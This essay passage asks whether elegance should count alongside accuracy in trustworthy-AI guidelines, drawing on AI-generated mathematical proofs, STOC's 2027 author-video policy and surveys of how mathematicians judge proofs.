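Metzinger, the philosopher in the expert group, thought the idea of trustworthy AI was confused. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an April 2019 article in *Der Tagesspiegel*, he wrote that only people can be trustworthy, not machines. An untrustworthy government or company can do more harm if its AI is good and robust. For example, face recognition that finds protesters in a crowd is more dangerous to them when it works well.

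Simion and Kelp's account gives a reason to dispute Metzinger's first point, since people do rely on machines to do what they are for. His second point is stronger, and it applies to both usefulness and accuracy. The police who use the face recognition system benefit from it by their own standards. Adding speed and convenience to the definition of technical robustness would only make the system more effective against the protesters.

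The expert group's answer was that a trustworthy system must also be lawful and ethical. Metzinger thought this was not enough. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state, but the group replaced the term with the milder "critical concerns". The AI Act later prohibited some forms of social scoring, which was part of what Metzinger wanted. For uses that remain legal, an assessment of benefit would have to cover both the people who gain from the system and those it harms. Otherwise, the police could complete it without mentioning the protesters.

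## Correct proofs that explain little: elegance

The first n odd numbers always add up to n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, which is 4². One way to prove this is by induction, which means showing that the statement is true for n = 1, and that if it is true for some number k, it is also true for k + 1. The first odd number is 1, which is 1². If the first k odd numbers add up to k², then adding the next one, 2k + 1, gives

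k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)²

so the statement is true for every n.

Another proof builds a square from L-shaped layers. Each digit below stands for a dot and gives the number of the dot's layer:

```
4 4 4 4
3 3 3 4
2 2 3 4
1 2 3 4
```

The layers have 1, 3, 5 and 7 dots. The layer that enlarges a k × k square has k dots along the top, k along the side and one in the corner. That makes 2k + 1, the next odd number. After n layers, the dots form n rows of n.

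Both proofs are correct and use the same algebra. But the induction only works for someone who already knows the answer is n², and many readers are convinced by it without seeing what odd numbers have to do with squares. The picture shows the connection and suggests a further result. A cube grows by layers of 3k² + 3k + 1 blocks, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 must equal 4³. People who call a correct solution elegant usually mean that it is simple, clear and illuminating in this way. The Guidelines' definition of accuracy cannot distinguish the two proofs, just as it could not distinguish two correct programs of different speed.

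### What people added to an AI's algorithm

In November 2026, AI helped solve an old problem about networks. Suppose a company wants to connect three towns, A, B and C, by cable. Connecting A to B costs 2 million euros, B to C costs 3 million and A to C costs 4 million. The cheapest way to connect all three is to build the first two links. Computer scientists call such a solution a minimum spanning tree, and for decades they had looked for a method that always finds one in linear time, which means that doubling the size of the network about doubles the time needed.

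Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented one in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three authors verified the work carefully, then simplified and clarified it.

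The new method will hardly save anyone time. A linear-time method that makes random choices already existed, and the best method without random choices was slower by a factor of less than five for any network a computer could store. The result is therefore valuable mostly for its ideas, which other researchers can use only if they understand them.

Verifying the algorithm gave other people a reason to trust it, though it did not make the algorithm more correct. The simplification made the paper clearer. If 300 researchers read the clearer version and it saves each one ten hours, it saves 3,000 hours in total, more than a year and a half of one person's work. It may also help readers see which steps would work for a different problem.

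### A proof that specialists could hardly read

The Unique Games Conjecture offers more detailed evidence, because a specialist described OpenAI's proof both before and after she understood it. According to the conjecture, for certain systems of equations, it is extremely hard to find a solution that satisfies just 1% of the equations, even if some solution satisfies 99% of them. OpenAI published the proof on 6 October 2026, among 372 new mathematical results, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

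Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, tried to read the paper that evening. In messages her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The paper cited earlier work without explaining why that work could be used despite known impossibility results, and she had to ask Astra to assemble two central claims from statements scattered through the text.

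Moshkovitz then studied the proof for weeks with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. In November she gave a three-hour lecture on it. According to *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026), she explained where earlier attempts had got stuck and how the AI's new code, a way of representing information with built-in redundancy, avoids the obstacle. She also pointed out smaller ideas that could be useful elsewhere, but she didn't have time to cover one of the main parts of the argument.

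The proof was no more correct in November than in October, but researchers who had never opened OpenAI's paper could now learn its main idea. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota thought that elegance has more to do with how mathematics is presented than with its content. By his standard, Moshkovitz added elegance to a proof she did not invent.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how prime numbers are distributed, will take longer to explain. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to produce it in November 2026, and it has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take 604 days. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson predicts that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years.

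Some AI proofs don't rely on length. One of OpenAI's results concerns how many colours it takes to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to prove that four colours are too few, and others later reduced the network to 509 points. Gasarch (2026) writes in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that when he heard OpenAI had ruled out five colours as well, he assumed the AI had searched for a larger network. The AI had instead shown that any colouring with five colours would lead to another with certain regular properties, and then that no such colouring exists.

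Other mathematicians' reactions varied widely. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called two of the solutions "deeply creative" because they applied a technique he knew well to problems that had little in common. But a colleague of Melissa Lee at Monash University found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin", according to a passage from Lee's article posted by theHigherGeometer (2026). The two opinions are compatible, since a paper can present a very good idea badly. They are also individual reactions from the first days after the release, so they do not show how often AI proofs are hard to read.

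### A conference that asks for explanations

For its 2027 meeting, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes with every paper. At least one author must appear in it and present the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. If they send no video, the conference treats the paper as withdrawn.

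STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares about it. The committee fears that speakers will be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers. It also expected a flood of submissions, so it limited each author to five and made all submissions public under the authors' names. The STOC website lists 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

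According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. This rule is harsh because a nervous student could lose the chance to present an important theorem, and a confident speaker might do well with a minor one. The committee describes its policies as experiments, and authors will not receive its decisions until February 2027.

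The video requirement tests how well authors can explain their proof, and only indirectly tests the proof's elegance, because a good teacher can explain an ugly proof. It is still relevant to the criticism of the Guidelines, because researchers whose field depends on correctness decided that a correct paper was not enough. They found a way to ask for understanding without defining or scoring elegance.

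### Can elegance be measured?

Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, studied what mathematicians mean by words such as "elegant" and "deep". They asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them doctoral students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and to rate from one to five how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of words whose ratings tended to rise and fall together.

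The analysis produced five groups. One consisted mostly of negative words such as "crude" and "flimsy", which hardly anyone had applied to their chosen proof, so Inglis and Aberdein set it aside. They called the other four groups aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. "Elegant" belonged clearly to aesthetics, "useful" to utility and "rigorous" to precision.

These qualities came out as separate dimensions, so a mathematician who finds a proof precise may or may not also find it beautiful or useful. The final calculation forced the dimensions to be independent, but Inglis and Aberdein chose it only after finding little overlap in a first version that allowed it. The five groups together accounted for 44.7% of the variation in the ratings, so four dimensions are a rough summary of how mathematicians judge proofs.

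The table shows how strongly ratings of some words correlated with ratings of "beautiful", where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| efficient | 0.33 |
| useful | 0.32 |
| precise | 0.28 |
| clear | 0.27 |
| simple | 0.08 |
| ugly | −0.48 |

The result for "simple" contradicts a long tradition. The mathematician Michael Atiyah called elegance and simplicity more or less synonymous, but the correlation between "elegant" and "simple" was only 0.15. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that simple proofs are easier to remember, so they come to mind first when someone asks for a beautiful one. The proof with the L-shaped layers may be a popular example for the same reason.

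This finding makes elegance harder to require. A definition such as "simple, clear and illuminating" combines qualities that do not reliably occur together, and a developer could satisfy one at the expense of the others. Asking for simplicity or clarity by name would be better.

The survey could not show whether mathematicians agree about a particular proof, because each participant chose a different one. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein therefore asked a group of mathematicians to assess the same proof. The mathematicians disagreed widely about its aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. This is a good reason not to let one inspector grade elegance, but it gives less support for treating elegance as uniquely subjective, because they also disagreed about precision, which few people would call a matter of taste.

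Other people's opinions also affect the ratings. In *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein report an experiment in which mathematicians' judgements of a proof's beauty tended to move towards those of others. A panel that discussed a system before grading it might therefore agree because its members had influenced one another.

Readers' ratings of a proof's beauty also seem to be a poor guide to whether they have understood it. Inglis (2026), in *When a proof feels beautiful (Even if you don't completely understand it)*, discusses a study in which people who said they understood a proof tended to rate it somewhat more highly, but participants' scores on two tests of understanding were almost unrelated to their ratings. Anyone who values elegance because it helps people learn should therefore test what readers have learned instead of asking whether they liked the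 proof.

### The case for including it

Supporters of elegance can appeal to two aims already in the Guidelines, because simple solutions are easier to explain and easier for others to check.

Computers have weakened the argument about checking, at least in mathematics. A Lean proof can be ugly and millions of lines long, and a computer will still find any step that doesn't follow. Aaronson observed in November that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. However, most results lack a complete certificate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete certificates for 42% of OpenAI's 372 results. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. People have to find the errors in results without a certificate, and clear text makes this much easier.

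The case for elegance is stronger when somebody has to change a solution later. Suppose two programs calculate housing benefit correctly, but one stores the income limit in a single place and the other repeats it in 40. When parliament raises the limit, a programmer has to make one change in the first program and 40 in the second. If the chance of missing each change is 1%, the chance of leaving at least one old figure in the second program is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Some families would then receive the wrong amount, although both programs were accurate the day before. In METR's study, the maintainers who rejected working AI-written code because it was wordy or ignored conventions may have had such changes in mind.

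Clear solutions also teach people something they can use elsewhere. In an update to *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson wrote that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could do many other things with them, some of practical value. He made an exception for anyone happy to leave the understanding to AI as well. Moshkovitz got through an almost unreadable paper with Astra's help, and if AI models can extract the ideas from any text, it matters less how well the original is written. But a reader who relies on an AI summary has to trust it, since Lean has checked only the proof. Moshkovitz also needed weeks of work with both AI and other experts.

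### The case against

Elegance sometimes conflicts with accuracy, and in medicine accuracy should usually take priority. Suppose a clinic can choose between a neural network that finds 18 of 20 melanomas and a short checklist that finds 15, with the same number of false alarms. The checklist is far simpler, and a medical student could learn it in an afternoon, but three more patients would go home with an undetected cancer.

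The Guidelines' transparency requirement also covers much of what is troubling about an ugly program. If doctors cannot find out why the network flagged a mole, the expert group asks for an explanation, and demanding beauty as well would not help them. But the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that transparency and beauty can differ. Anyone can inspect all 17.4 million lines, yet mathematicians still do not understand why the hypothesis is true. Transparency covers such a case only if it means an explanation that a person can follow, rather than access to every step. The Guidelines' principle of explicability fits that meaning better.

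A regulator could hardly enforce a duty to be elegant, because a provider fined for an inelegant program would appeal and could easily find experts who admired the code. But the practical advantages of elegance can be measured. An inspector could give an engineer who has never seen the benefits program a new income limit to add, then record how long the change takes and how many errors remain. Both sides could check these results. Such a test would be too expensive for a film recommender, but reasonable for software that a benefits office will have to update every year.
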